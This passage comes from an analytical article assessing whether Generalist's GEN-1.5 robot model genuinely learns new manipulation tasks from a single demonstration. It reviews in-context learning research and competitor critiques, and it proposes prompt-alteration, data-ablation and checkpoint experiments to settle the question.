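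This complicates Generalist's statement that adaptation becomes very efficient "past a certain threshold of pretraining". If the threshold depends on variety, eight more months of recordings from the same few jobs might not help. Recordings from thousands of homes and workplaces probably contain enormous variety, but there is no obvious way to count the tasks in them, so the regression numbers can't be applied to GEN-1.5. A bigger model might not help either, because adding layers raised the threshold in the regression experiments.

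Raventós and colleagues also gave the model several examples of one task in every training sequence. Their results show how variety affects a model trained that way, but not whether continuous recordings of daily life would have the same effect.

### The ability can also fade

In some of Chan and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning appeared early in training and then weakened as the network stored more information in its weights.

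Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked inside small networks to find out why (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). In-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy that uses both the context and the weights. The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of the network, and in-context learning could emerge quickly only while the hybrid was slowly developing.

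Task recognition and task learning also seem to compete. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both in language models during pretraining and found that stronger competition correlated with worse in-context learning.

So GEN-1.5's one-shot learning may not improve even if its prediction error falls. A model that has memorized how people open jars needs a demonstration less. The ability is less likely to fade if Generalist keeps adding new activities to the training data, because the model then can't memorize them all. The company has published only one one-shot average, so outsiders can't tell whether the ability was growing, stable or declining in August 2026.

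### Were the tasks new to the model?

Skild AI argues that recent work on in-context learning for manipulation, including GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT, mostly covers tasks that are short or already present in the pretraining data. Generalist agrees that its tasks are short. Skild, a direct competitor, has no access to Generalist's data, so its claim about what the pretraining data contains is an inference.

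The inference is reasonable, though, because tasks that Generalist says were "not engineered into the pretraining data beforehand" could still be common in the recordings. If people opened a jar once in every 100 hours, 500,000 hours of recordings would include it 5,000 times. Generalist has published a search for similar scenes only for the brush task, which used fine-tuning, and not for any of the ten tasks in the one-shot average.

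The company also says it prompts the model "without regard to the pretraining data distribution". This suggests that it did not pick tasks because they resembled the training data, but also that nobody checked for overlap.

However, the ability to follow prompts could still have emerged from pretraining even if the tasks were familiar. A model could know how to open jars and stack cups without having been trained to use a recording to choose between them. If GEN-1.5 can reliably make that choice without such training, the ability has emerged, even if the model learned nothing new about opening jars. Familiar tasks would undermine the stronger claim that the robot learns a new skill from one demonstration.

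Jim Fan raises a different problem in comments that Skild quotes. He notes that with enough data, a robot can do many things without any demonstration, such as picking up an unfamiliar object in a familiar kind of scene. In that case, the prompt would not be the reason the robot succeeded.

Paxton's remark that developers often have to train robot models for in-context learning is fair for earlier systems, but many of those systems could not have shown the ability. A policy that uses only the current camera image cannot take a demonstration as input, however much data it trained on. GEN-1.5 combines a long context with very large-scale pretraining, so the failure of models that are smaller or have shorter contexts is little evidence about what GEN-1.5 can do.

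### Experiments that could settle it

The easiest experiments would alter the prompt and leave the model alone. They follow the same logic as Pan and colleagues' random answers and arbitrary symbols:

| Prompt | If the model only recognizes familiar tasks | If it learns from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Video of opening a jar, with recorded actions from another task | It still opens the jar | It does worse |
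| Pieces of the clip in shuffled order | Little change | It does worse when the order matters |
| Tapping a cup twice with a marker, then laying the marker down | It does something more usual, such as putting the marker in the cup | It copies the taps |

The model might also do poorly with a mismatched or shuffled clip just because the input is strange, so the tapping test would be the most convincing. Generalist would need about 200 attempts with each kind of prompt, or 20 on each of its ten tasks, to reliably detect a drop in success from 59% to 45%.

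Deleting a task from the pretraining data would be a more direct test of novelty. Removing only jars might change little, since people also twist the caps off bottles and tubes. Generalist could remove jars from one training run, all screw-on lids from another, and an equal amount of unrelated data from a third as a control. If the model trained without screw-on lids could still open a jar after one demonstration, it would be combining more general skills. Repeating GEN-1.5's full pretraining for each run would be far too expensive, but smaller models might be enough if they can follow prompts.

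The same approach could test the two explanations for emergence. One model could train on spans that contain repeated cycles, and another on the same amount of data without them. If both followed prompts equally well, repetitive work would not be the cause. Burstiness is harder to isolate because repeated work is also bursty. A useful comparison would be recordings where the same object keeps reappearing but the person does something different with it each time.

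Finally, Generalist could test saved copies of the model from different months. It would need to give each copy the same tasks, with and without the same prompts, because a better model would also succeed more often unprompted. The gap between the prompted and unprompted success rates would show when the model started to use demonstrations and whether that ability later faded.

A sudden rise in success could come from gradual improvement in the underlying ability. If a task has five stages and the success rate of each improves from 70% to 90%, success on the whole task goes from 17% to 59%.

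Part of this test doesn't even require a robot. Generalist already has about 50 demonstrations of each of the ten tasks. It could put one in the context window, measure how well the model predicts the actions in another, and compare this with the error after a clip of a different task:

$$G = L_{\text{different task}} - L_{\text{same task}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, and $G$ is positive if the matching demonstration helps. Fifty demonstrations give 2,450 ordered pairs per task, so the measurement could be quite precise, and Generalist could repeat it on every saved copy. It would include the switch between two separate recordings, the part of physical prompting that pretraining never contained, but it would not show whether the robot can finish the task.
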